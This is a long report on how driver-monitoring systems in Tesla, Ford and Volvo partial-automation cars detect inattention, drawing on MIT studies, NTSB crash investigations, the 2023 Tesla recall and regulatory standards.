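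Drivers who let go of the wheel may still be watching the road. In the seconds before a first-phase reminder, drivers looked at the road, windows or mirrors 77% of the time. Gaspar and Carney's Autopilot drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead, which is a narrower definition, so the moments before a reminder do not stand out as especially inattentive. But 46% of the clips included at least one task that used both the hands and the eyes, such as handling a phone or eating, so we can't assume that most of the hands-off drivers were supervising carefully and just disliked holding the wheel.

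False alarms may also have encouraged the habit of nudging the wheel only now and then. A driver who rests a hand on the wheel as instructed but still gets a reminder every few miles has little reason to keep it there, since a nudge every few minutes works just as well and leaves both hands free in between. The study did not test this explanation, but it would fit both the many false alarms in the first week and the hands-free driving that followed. IIHS president David Harkey similarly says that if people are trained to equate attention with nudging the wheel, "that's exactly what they'll do."

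Drivers' behavior after reminders suggests that they return their hands to the wheel to satisfy the alert rather than to supervise the automation. As the month went on, drivers who let go again did so sooner, and drivers did secondary tasks nearly as much after a reminder as before it. In the Volvo trial, the group with the most insistent reminder let go for only a few seconds at a time but was still the most occupied with other tasks.

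A lasting benefit from the reminders is harder to show because every car in the study issued them, leaving no drivers without reminders for comparison. Hands-free driving might have increased even more without them. The fall in escalated reminders shows that drivers adapted to the system's limits, which is some benefit because a 15-second lapse is more dangerous than a three-second one. Whether this outweighs the extra short lapses depends on how many of them occurred outside the coded clips.

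Mueller and colleagues suggest earlier reminders and faster escalation, adjusted to how often a driver has recently triggered them, but acknowledge that this needs testing. With a torque sensor, earlier reminders would also interrupt people already holding the wheel more often, and faster escalation would add a loud tone. Stricter timing would be easier to accept if the monitor could distinguish drivers holding the wheel from drivers holding a phone in both hands.

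### Sixteen lockouts

Four of the 14 drivers were locked out, 16 times in total. One was locked out 12 times, another twice, and the other two once each. Mueller and colleagues had expected few or no lockouts.

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the next three. The team concludes that the slowdown and loss of access deter people who repeatedly stop paying attention. But one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts and so dominates the trend, and the drivers prone to escalated reminders may have used Autopilot less later in the month.

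The risk of a lockout once a reminder had escalated also stayed about the same for most of the month. It was 24% in each of the first two weeks, 25% in the third and 11% in the fourth, though the fourth week had only nine escalated reminders, one of which led to a lockout. Lockouts therefore became rarer mainly because fewer reminders reached the second phase, and there is little sign that drivers who had missed the silent phase became better at responding to the tone. The average time from phase 3 to the end of a lockout sequence fell from 10.0 to 5.7 seconds, but the last figure comes from a single event and the trend was not statistically significant.

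Annotators could code the driver's eyes in only five of the 16 lockouts and the hands in nine. In eight of those nine, at least one hand was on the wheel when the first alert began. Light contact with the wheel could explain why the alerts started, but an attentive driver should still have responded to the tones before being locked out. The driver may have been distracted with one hand resting on the wheel, or may have tried to respond but applied too little torque. These explanations are hard to distinguish without the missing glance data, and because 12 of the lockouts came from one person, the answer may not generalize well to other drivers.

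Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds of a lockout. They may have missed the message that Autopilot was unavailable, or hoped it was wrong. Either way, they did not choose to drive manually after the slowdown alone, and the lockout forced them to do so at least until the next trip.

### The 2023 recall

The study's cars ran software released between early 2021 and mid-2022. According to Mueller and colleagues, Autopilot did not use the cars' cabin cameras to monitor drivers. But Tesla was already beginning to use the camera elsewhere. In 2021 release notes collected in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*, Tesla says the camera can detect inattention while Autopilot is on. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and some of the later study cars may have had a form of camera monitoring. However, all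 the reminders that the team analyzed told the driver to turn the wheel.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that the investigation found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars to install new software. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* acknowledges that the controls on the automatic steering "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

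NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes, two of which address problems that the MIT studies had measured. Tesla made the text of the reminders larger and moved them higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y, closer to the driver's line of sight. This could shorten the time drivers spend looking at the display after each reminder. Tesla also made monitoring stricter just after the driver switches Autopilot on, when Morando and colleagues found a sudden increase in looks down and at the center stack.

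The third change made monitoring stricter near traffic lights and stop signs when the car was off the highway. The fourth added a one-week suspension after three or five lockouts, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera. The fifth was a setting that let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting on, steering against Autopilot also switched off cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver was less likely to think Autopilot was still steering. The setting was off by default in existing cars, and drivers could turn it off if it was on.

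#### Evidence on the recall's effect

In April 2024, NHTSA reopened the question of whether the recall had worked, after identifying 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Six involved a loss of tire grip, and five followed an accidental steering movement that turned off automatic steering but left cruise control on. The recall therefore did not eliminate the types of crash that NHTSA had investigated, but judging whether they became rarer would require the number of miles driven before and after the update.

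NHTSA also tested the cars and found no difference in when the warnings began between the old software and the new software with the camera covered. A driver in a car without a working camera may therefore have received much the same first reminder as the people in Mueller and colleagues' study. Tesla later changed the sensitivity of the stricter monitoring at the start of Autopilot use, which makes a simple comparison of cars before and after the recall even harder.

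The letter requested the data needed for a better comparison, namely the number of hands-on-wheel warnings and the miles driven, by month before the recall and by week after it. Those figures could show whether reminders became more or less frequent across the fleet, but not why. A lower rate might mean that drivers held the wheel more, or that the software was less likely to issue a reminder when they didn't.

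IIHS's safeguard ratings cannot settle the matter either, because the Tesla software listed on its IIHS ratings page, version 2023.7.10, predates the recall.

### From the wheel to the camera

In 2024, Tesla made the cabin camera its main way of judging attention. According to release notes quoted by Notebookcheck, a technology website, Tesla would use torque-based monitoring only in cars without a cabin camera or when the camera could not see well, such as when the driver wore sunglasses or a low-brimmed hat. Drivers who kept their eyes on the road would receive far fewer reminders to touch the wheel.

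The current rules depend on which system the driver is using. Autosteer, the steering function in Autopilot, still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, according to the September 2026 version of Tesla's manual page *Autosteer*. The car still detects hands through torque, although it may also use the camera to check where they are. The message to apply a slight turning force is the same one that drivers in the 2021–22 study saw.

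Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a more capable Level 2 system that also handles turns, traffic lights and city streets. In April 2025, Tesla still required drivers using FSD to keep their hands on the wheel. By May 2026, Tesla's US manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* instead told them to stay attentive and be ready to take over. The car warns drivers if its camera detects a handheld device or sees them repeatedly look away. The reminder to turn the wheel appears only when the camera cannot clearly see the driver's hands and arms. In August 2026, Tesla's manual for older Model S cars still required hands on the wheel.

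Both systems lock out drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings, and Tesla calls each lockout a "strikeout". After five strikeouts, drivers lose access to both systems for one week. The penalty has changed several times. In late 2022, the electric-car news site InsideEVs reported a two-week suspension from an earlier version of FSD after five lockouts. The 2024 rules erased one strikeout for every seven days without a new one, and the current rules erase one after three and a half days.

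The driver with 12 lockouts in Mueller and colleagues' study must have had at least five in the first week, because the other three drivers had only four in total all month. Under the current rule, that driver would probably have lost access for a week, unless a gap of three and a half days had erased a strikeout. The other three would not have come close to a suspension. A driver locked out once every four days would not either, because each strikeout would be erased before the next. The rule therefore penalizes clusters of lockouts and has little effect on drivers who ignore the alerts less often.

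#### What the camera can miss

A camera should prevent many of the false alarms caused by a light grip and make a knee on the wheel less useful. But drivers have found ways around the camera. Darius Popa, in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026), describes owners using sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves placed in front of the lens. According to Tesla's manual, the monitoring works even when the driver wears sunglasses.

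The 43 videos in Popa's title come from an NBC News investigation and appear to show people asleep or otherwise distracted in moving Teslas; 17 date from 2026. Because people chose to post them online, the videos don't measure how common this is, and some may be staged. They do suggest that the camera has not stopped every driver from sleeping at the wheel. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the monitoring with the camera blocked or with drivers wearing hats and sunglasses.

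Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects drowsiness. Unlike a lockout, which takes the automation away from an inattentive driver, this message recommends it to someone who may soon be unable to pay attention. A drowsy driver might stay in the lane more reliably with FSD on, but would have trouble noticing its mistakes. Tesla's claims that FSD makes older people safer raise the same problem. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that the company's fine print still requires the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road.

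European drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch on Tesla's FSD. The Dutch vehicle authority approved the system in April 2026 after 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometers of driving in Europe. Five more EU countries accepted the Dutch certificate. The assessment could contain useful evidence on how drivers respond to the camera's warnings, but it is confidential at Tesla's request.

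Counts of wheel reminders from newer cars will not be comparable with those from 2021 and 2022, because an FSD driver whose hands and arms are visible to the camera may go a whole trip without a reminder, even if that driver is no more attentive. To measure the effect of the new monitoring, researchers would have to film drivers throughout their trips and record where they look and what their hands do, independently of the car's alerts.

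## Eyes-on-road alerts and what two fatal crashes showed about them

The designer of a camera-based reminder chooses how long the driver may look away before an alert and how long the driver must look back at the road to cancel it. Ford's rules for the 2022 Mustang Mach-E are public because the NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in which a Mach-E was running BlueCruise in hands-free mode.

### How Ford's gaze timer works

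A camera on top of the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. Software sorts the driver's gaze into zones, such as the windshield, the instrument cluster, the center screen, the front side windows and the footwells. It counts only gaze at the windshield as attentive and starts a timer when the driver looks anywhere else.

The first alert comes after the driver has looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, a message appears there without a sound, and a chime follows 3 seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the message and the chime come together. A driver who still doesn't look back at the road gets a continuous sound and a vibration, and then the car brakes. It slows to about 6 mph if it detects the lane lines and has no vehicle ahead, or stops if it can't detect the lines.

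A 0.2-second look at the windshield is enough to reset the timer. Ford told NTSB that, in what it called an atypical case, a driver who gets an alert for looking far from the road, such as at the floor, has to look at the road for longer.

A driver could therefore look away for 5 seconds, look ahead for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. The driver would be looking away 96% of the time and would see the road for 2.3 seconds per minute. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 170 meters each time the driver looked away.

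Few people would drive like that for long. A driver reading something on a screen would more naturally look away for 1.5 seconds, then ahead for 0.3, repeatedly. This driver looks away 83% of the time, but the timer never reaches even a third of the 5 seconds needed to trigger an alert. Shortening the limit to 3 seconds would catch the first driver but still not this one.

The monitor also does not detect drowsiness or intoxication. Ford's separate drowsiness feature relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it works only when the driver steers manually.

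### San Antonio

On February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving his Ford Mach-E from San Antonio toward Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the center screen to a charging station. At 9:48 p.m. the car hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the center lane, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was traveling at 74.7 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was probably almost four times the Texas legal limit.

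The road was straight and lit, and the Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed. A driver ahead of him had changed lanes in time to avoid it.

He had experience with the system, having bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. A log that the car sent to Ford covers about ten minutes of the trip, ending five and a half minutes before the crash. In that time, BlueCruise twice dropped from hands-free to hands-on mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel. Both times, the torque sensor registered his hands within two seconds. He evidently understood these reminders, and the crash illustrates how little a quick response reveals about a driver's attention a few minutes later.

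#### Two alerts in the last half minute

A second log recorded the gaze alerts. The car displayed a message and sounded a chime 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the impact. Each alert meant the driver had looked away continuously for at least 5 seconds, or at least 8 if he had been looking at the instrument cluster.

No alert was active in the last 5 seconds before the crash, so the monitor must have registered a look at the road within about three seconds of the second alert, when the Honda was between 170 and 270 meters ahead. If the driver had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, at 7 meters per second squared, he would have stopped in about 130 meters. Apparently the alert brought his eyes back to the road while he still had room to stop, and then he looked down again.

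The driver may not have recognized the danger. The NTSB thinks the main sign that the Honda was stationary was its image growing as he approached, and the image grows slowly at 200 meters. He also had little reason to expect a stopped car in sparse traffic. A longer look would have helped with both problems, but the monitor did not require one.

#### The last five seconds

The car's monitoring module recorded his gaze five times a second until the impact. The distances below assume a constant speed.

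| Where he looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda when the look began |
|---|---|---|
| Center screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| Center screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| Center screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked at the road for 1.0 of the 5 seconds. (One passage of the NTSB report gives a maximum total of 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of his longest single look, and the report's analysis uses 1 second.) The monitor classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

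The module took a photograph 2 seconds before the impact, during the driver's 1.6-second look at the screen. His head is turned slightly to the right, with one eye apparently closed and the other partly open. He could be reading the screen, which was below and to his right, or he could be blinking. NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and police saw no signs of intoxication.

Looks this short can be enough to spot a hazard, but mainly when people expect one. NTSB cites a laboratory study in which half of the video clips of road scenes contained a hazard. Younger participants needed about a quarter of a second of video to reach 80% accuracy, and older ones needed almost half a second. Another study was much closer to driving on a quiet interstate at night, because only 1% of its scenes contained a hazard. Participants in that study missed 57% of the obvious hazards.

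When the driver took the first of his three looks at the road, it was already too late to stop. If he had recognized the Honda then and braked hard 1.5 seconds later, he would still have hit it, but at about 26 mph.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Mach-E at 72 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the speed limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra without braking, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

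The monitor issued a gaze alert 26 seconds before the impact, and her eyes were back on the road three seconds later, according to the log. For the last 5 seconds, the monitor recorded an unbroken look at the windshield and classified her as attentive with high confidence. That is a perfect score on the share of time spent looking ahead, the measure on which the San Antonio driver failed most clearly.

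The module's photograph suggests otherwise. It shows her facing forward with both eyes open, her left hand holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel with the thumb wrapped around it. The NTSB thinks the object was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators did not have access to the phone and could not rule out that she was using another app.

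NTSB ran its test with a phone at the top of the steering wheel because of this photograph. In a parked Mach-E, investigators matched a man's posture to hers. The monitor classified his looks at the phone as looks at the road, whether he held it upright or sideways, but correctly classified a look at a marker just below the windshield as off the road. The software estimated gaze direction accurately enough, but the camera points at the driver's face and cannot see an object between the wheel and the windshield.

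The test used one man in one car, and it shows what the monitor would have allowed but can't establish what the driver was doing before the crash. NTSB infers from the phone's position that she was avoiding alerts. The alert 26 seconds before the crash is consistent with this, since she might have raised the phone in response. But people also hold a phone high to see traffic beyond it, and the log does not record when she picked it up.

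Inattention was also only one of several causes. NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the legal standard of 0.08, and a blood test found the active compound in cannabis. Her speed also left her less time to react. Given the road's curve and crest, she had a clear view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet away, a distance that takes 5 seconds to cover at 71 mph but almost 8 at the speed limit. Another car swerved around the Elantra just ahead of her and may have hidden it for part of that time. An alcohol-impaired driver who was watching the road might also have failed to react, so without the separate test, the crash would be weak evidence about the monitor.

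### A deliberate check or an ordinary glance

Pnina Gershon, who led the Super Cruise study, used the two crashes to explain check behaviors, which are brief looks at the road and touches of the wheel. She regards them as ways drivers adapt to being monitored (MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology*, 2026).

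She defines the glance by its effect, which is to meet the monitor's threshold without fully restoring attention. But her example, a driver who looks up just long enough to avoid an alert, also involves a purpose. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road clearly had that effect, but it is much less certain that he intended them to avoid an alert.

Two facts suggest that the driver may have been looking at the road deliberately, only to reset the alert timer. After he heard two chimes within half a minute, his looks away from the road shortened from at least 5 seconds to at most 1.6 seconds. His looks at the road were also very short.

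However, a driver trying to keep Ford's timer from running out needs to look up only once every 5 seconds, and he looked up three times. People who read a screen while driving commonly look back and forth between it and the road, with or without a driver-monitoring system. He was looking for a charging station, so he had a reason to keep returning to the screen. He had also let the timer run out twice, which a driver who had learned its timing would probably have avoided. It therefore seems more likely that he was looking back and forth as drivers ordinarily do, although the second chime may have made him look up more often.

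Five seconds of one man's driving cannot separate the two explanations, but data from many drivers could. Deliberate checks should produce many looks away that end just before the alert is due, at 4 to 5 seconds in a Ford and earlier in a car with a shorter timer. Ordinary alternation should produce looks away of one or two seconds, whatever the timer.

The distinction also affects how to fix the problem. Stricter timing puts pressure on a driver who deliberately times glances to avoid alerts, though that driver may learn the new limit too. A driver absorbed in a map doesn't know anything needs correcting, because the monitor counts each short look up as attention.

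Gershon also points out that looks at a multipurpose screen are hard to interpret. The San Antonio driver's looks at his map were related to driving, and a monitor that exempted such looks would have been even less likely to warn him.

### What two crashes say about everyday driving

The crashes show that Ford's monitor could rate a driver as attentive when he was looking away 80% of the time, and that it could not distinguish looking at a phone at the top of the wheel from looking at the road. It would take far more cases to show how often these failures occur or how much they add to the risk of a crash.

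Investigators examined these drives because people died, but other BlueCruise drivers may show the same glance pattern every day without crashing. Drivers without automation also run into stopped cars while reading maps. Ford's module stores gaze data only after an event such as an airbag deployment or sudden braking, so it holds no record of uneventful drives for comparison.

Crash counts don't fill the gap. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, three of them fatal, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all makers. NTSB attributes much of the difference to how companies learn of crashes. 83% of Tesla's reports came from data sent by its cars. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB called.

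NTSB also concluded that both drivers relied too heavily on the automation. For San Antonio, the best evidence is the two looks of at least 5 seconds, because a person steering by hand at 75 mph would find it hard to look away that long without drifting out of the lane. The looks of 1.0 to 1.6 seconds just before the crash are weaker evidence, because drivers also look at screens for that long when driving manually, even if automation tends to lengthen those looks.

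#### How quickly drivers look up

In the logs, the San Antonio driver looked at the road within about three seconds of his second eyes-on alert, and the Philadelphia driver within about three seconds of hers. These rough measurements don't establish how quickly drivers typically respond, because they come from only two people, both of whom went on to crash and one of whom was drunk.

The larger studies of reminders and requests did not measure how drivers respond to eyes-on-road alerts. Mueller and colleagues timed how long drivers took to put their hands back on the wheel after a reminder to do so, in cars that issued no eyes-on reminders. Gershon and colleagues tracked where drivers using Super Cruise looked after a request to take over the steering, when they have a reason to look at the instrument cluster as well as the road.

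Ford has been collecting data that could give a better answer. The log that recorded both drivers' gaze alerts comes from a program covering a limited number of randomly selected cars. It includes the time of each alert, the car's speed and whether the driver's eyes are on the road. Records from thousands of uneventful trips could show how quickly drivers look up and how soon the next alert follows. They would not show whether a driver who looked up took in the traffic, which would have to be tested in experiments.

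### What NTSB recommended and how Ford responded

NTSB found that Ford's monitoring "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction" because brief looks ahead can reset the timer. It asked Ford to make three changes in new vehicles, and asked NHTSA to require the same of all new cars with Level 2 systems:

- warn drivers when short looks away add up over a longer period
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone or other object in front of it
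- time the first alert and later ones so that drivers spend as little time as possible looking away

NTSB did not set thresholds for any of these. Ford could count short looks with the gaze data it already has, but the second change, detecting a phone above the steering wheel, requires a camera view of the phone or the hands holding it.

NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International to jointly develop performance standards for driver monitoring. SAE never replied, and NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that it had the expertise to develop standards alone. NTSB (2026) asked Ford and the US transportation agencies, in letters dated April 14, 2026, to respond to the new recommendations within 90 days.

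Shepardson reported for Reuters on the day of the NTSB hearing that Ford pointed out that one of the two drivers had been impaired by alcohol and promised only to take the recommendations "under serious consideration". NHTSA had three open investigations into BlueCruise at the time. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of the system.

### Resetting the timer or adding up the looks

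A timer that resets whenever the driver looks at the road measures only the current look away. An accumulation rule adds up the time spent looking away over a longer period, so a quick look ahead does not erase it. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, has such a rule. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a "short distraction" as a total of 10 seconds looking away within 30 seconds. Carmakers can also earn points with other methods of detecting the same behavior.

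The event ends when the driver has looked at the road for long enough to understand the situation, which NTSB gives as 2 seconds in its description of the October 2025 version of the protocol. This 2-second minimum matters as much as the 10-second total. For each of four rules, the table shows the most extreme glance pattern that a driver who knew the rule could use without getting an alert.

| Rule | Pattern | Time looking away |
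|---|---|---|
| 5-second timer, reset by a 0.2-second look | 5 s away, 0.2 s ahead | 96% |
| 3-second timer, reset by a 0.2-second look | 3 s away, 0.2 s ahead | 94% |
| 3-second timer plus a 10-second total, cleared by a 2-second look | 10 s away in four looks with 0.2 s between them, then 2 s ahead | 79% |
| 10-second total in any 30 seconds, never cleared | 10 s away, 20 s ahead | 33% |

Cutting Ford's timer to 3 seconds would barely change the extreme case. Adding a limit on total time looking away helps more, but if a 2-second look at the road resets the total, the driver can still look away for most of the trip. The main benefit is that the driver must look at the road properly at least once every 12 or 13 seconds. The maximum time spent looking away is low only if the total never resets.

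#### Would it have helped in San Antonio?

According to the logs, the driver looked away for at least 14 of the last 34 seconds before the crash. That total consists of 5 seconds before each of the two alerts and 4 of the last 5 seconds before impact. If both alerts came after 8 seconds of looking away, the total is 20 seconds, and it could be much higher because the logs leave gaps. The NTSB places this time in the last 30 seconds, but the look that caused the first alert must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact.

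If he never looked at the road for 2 full seconds between the two alerts, a 10-second total would have run out and triggered a warning by the second alert, 8 seconds before the impact. He got a chime then anyway. But a quick look up would not have cleared the total, so the car could have kept warning him, which might have kept his eyes on the road long enough to see the Honda.

If he did look up for 2 seconds between the alerts, the total would have reset to zero, and the next warning might have come too late or not at all. An accumulation rule would have detected his inattention more reliably than Ford's timer did, but it is uncertain whether it would have prevented the crash.

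#### The cost in false alarms

Stricter limits on total time looking away would also trigger alerts for drivers who are paying attention. In Anderson and colleagues' study, Tesla owners on surface streets with the automation on looked away from the view straight ahead for an average of 6.88 seconds in every 30. Many ordinary stretches must come close to 10 seconds, and some of that time goes to mirrors and side windows. Under Ford's definition of an attentive look, a driver checking carefully before a lane change would reach the limit sooner than one staring blankly ahead.

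Euro NCAP allows carmakers to treat looks at mirrors and instruments differently from looks at a screen or footwell. For driving-related looks, it awards points only for making the car's collision and lane systems more sensitive during the look, not for warning the driver. This avoids unnecessary warnings when a driver checks a mirror, but it depends on the car telling the two kinds of look apart. Frequent false alarms could teach drivers to ignore these warnings, as they may have done with reminders to hold the wheel.

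### Current requirements

Rules differ most visibly in how long a driver may look away at a time. *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) reports that all new cars in the European Union must now warn distracted drivers, with or without automation. A separate United Nations regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers partial automation. It took effect on September 22, 2024, and applies in Europe but not in the United States. Shortly before countries voted on the UN text, Mütze (2024) described the time limits in both sets of rules in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, written for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group.

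| Rule | First alert for one long look away | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2022 Mach-E | 5 s | Chime by 8 s, then sound, vibration and braking | Maker's own design |
| Euro NCAP, 2026 | 3 to 4 s | Driver may count as unresponsive 3 s after the warning | Voluntary rating |
| EU distraction warning, per Mütze | 3.5 s above 50 km/h, 6 s at 20 to 49 km/h | Up to 1.5 s longer in exceptional cases at the higher speeds | Mandatory |
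| UN driver-assistance draft of January 2024, per Mütze | 5 s | Stronger warning 3 s later | Basis of UN approval |
| IIHS, 2024 | Through two senses by 10 s | Third sense or slowing by 20 s, slowing by 35 s | Voluntary rating |

Ford's alert times of 5 and 3 seconds match the UN draft, and its first alert comes sooner than the IIHS limit requires. NTSB calls both the Euro NCAP and IIHS tests more stringent than Ford's system. The IIHS test is more stringent in checking for a handheld object, but not in its time limit. In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver's longest look away was 1.6 seconds, too short to trigger an alert under any of the limits in the table.

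ETSC's preferred limit of 2 seconds would also leave short looks uncounted. Mütze argues for it because longer looks carry a higher crash risk. It would interrupt many dangerous looks that a 5-second limit allows, including the two long ones that preceded the alerts in San Antonio.

Where the driver looks can matter more than how long they look away from the road. According to Mütze, the EU's general rule requires a car to detect long looks at the lap or feet but not at the dashboard, where many drivers mount their phones and most cars have their screens. This rule alone would not have required the car to warn the San Antonio driver. ETSC persuaded the drafters of the UN regulation to count looking at the dashboard as looking away from the road, even when the driver is using it for navigation.

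Euro NCAP goes further on phones and gives full points only if a car detects repeated looks at a phone in the lap, on a mount, in front of the instrument cluster, or at the upper left or right of the steering wheel. The car must also detect a phone held up against the windshield, except in the central part of the driver's view. The object in the Philadelphia photograph was near the top of the wheel, roughly between 11 and 1 o'clock. A car could therefore earn full points and perhaps still miss a phone held directly in front of the road, where it blocks the most of the driver's view.

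The protocol also allows makers to let drivers silence distraction warnings for the rest of a trip by acknowledging the first one, provided that the car also responds to distraction by making its safety systems more sensitive. That may be a sensible concession to people driving manually. But drivers supervising automation would lose the reminder when they may still be tempted to look away. Euro NCAP's separate grading of assisted driving, in which a car must score at least 50% for driver monitoring, is therefore especially important for them.

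The UN rules are still changing. A March 2026 proposal would revise the test of whether a driver is visually engaged and the conditions under which a car on a highway can go without asking for hands on the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A UN working party has adopted draft amendments to the same regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a regulation tracker, Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but worried that longer hands-off driving and maneuvers started by the car would bring these systems too close to full automation.

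## Experiments on whether compliant drivers are ready to act

Everyday recordings rarely contain a sudden hazard, so they cannot show whether a driver who answers reminders would also respond to danger. When they do contain one, it is often because someone crashed, as in the BlueCruise cases, and researchers cannot compare that driver with others who avoided the same hazard. Experiments allow this comparison by giving many people the same hazard at the same moment. They are less realistic, because participants know they are in a study and researchers cannot put them in real danger.

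In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars published the most direct test, three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues timed the reactions of the 76 drivers who could have crashed.

### Half an hour of near-perfect driving

The participants were Volvo employees whose work did not involve developing automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a track near Gothenburg, Sweden, and followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The automation steered and kept its distance almost flawlessly. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable replica of a car or a filled garbage bag.

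Drivers could first see the object across a curve, 206 meters before they reached it. Covering that distance at that speed takes about 11 seconds, although Victor's team gives 14. The car ahead then hid the object until the swerve, and drivers could fully see it again only 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver braking at 7 meters per second squared had to react within about 1.1 seconds to stop in time. Steering around the object was easier because there was no other traffic, and most drivers avoided it that way.

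One experiment measured what 30 drivers did with little instruction and no reminders. The researchers told them that the car could drive the whole route by itself but that they should supervise it, with their hands off the wheel and their phones away. All 30 looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight. One driver looked at the center of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds, the longest look away from the road. Another was asleep when the object appeared. This car braked by itself, so nobody could crash, but only one driver had started steering before it braked.

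In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. All 76 drivers got eyes-on reminders, which a researcher in the back seat triggered while watching video of the driver's face. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual about the system's limits and their own responsibility. The other 60 had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom, which included a video of an obstacle the system would not detect. Half of these 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder after letting go for five seconds.

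| Reminders | Instruction | Object | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes-on | Manual | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Eyes-on | Training | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Eyes-on | Training | Replica car | 3 of 15 |
| Eyes-on and hands-on | Training | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Eyes-on and hands-on | Training | Replica car | 5 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed, or 28%. The differences between the groups are no larger than chance could produce.

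### What the reminders achieved

The reminders changed where drivers looked. None of the 16 drivers with the manual looked away for more than eight seconds. A median of 7.0% of their looks away lasted more than two seconds, compared with 11.3% among the drivers without reminders. But they looked away more often, about 664 times an hour compared with 566, so their total time watching the road was only slightly higher (82% compared with 79%). The two groups also had different instructions and displays, so the reminders may not account for all of the difference.

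The difference was larger between 15 and 10 seconds before drivers reached the object, when those with reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time and those without them 76%. The reminders made drivers good supervisors by the measures that a driver monitoring system uses, but more than a quarter of the drivers who got them still hit the object.

Most of the drivers who crashed were looking straight at what they hit. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, and the five drivers in the manual group who crashed kept their eyes on it throughout the last five. But among the 60 trained drivers, 38% of those who crashed looked away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Looking away then could have made a driver miss part of the warning from the swerving car, so inattention probably contributed to some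 of the crashes.

The drivers' hand positions varied more. None of the five drivers in the manual group who crashed touched the wheel in the last 15 seconds, while all 11 who avoided the bag had taken hold of it by the last five seconds. This difference is weaker evidence for keeping hands on the wheel than it appears, because a driver who has decided to steer has to grab the wheel first. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel throughout also crashed, and seven of those nine already had their hands on it 15 seconds before impact.

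### Seeing the object and expecting the car to act

Victor's team concluded that many of these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. Eleven of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they realized too late that they had to intervene. One recalled thinking at first that "it might handle this". According to a further analysis summarized by Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of all the drivers who crashed had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

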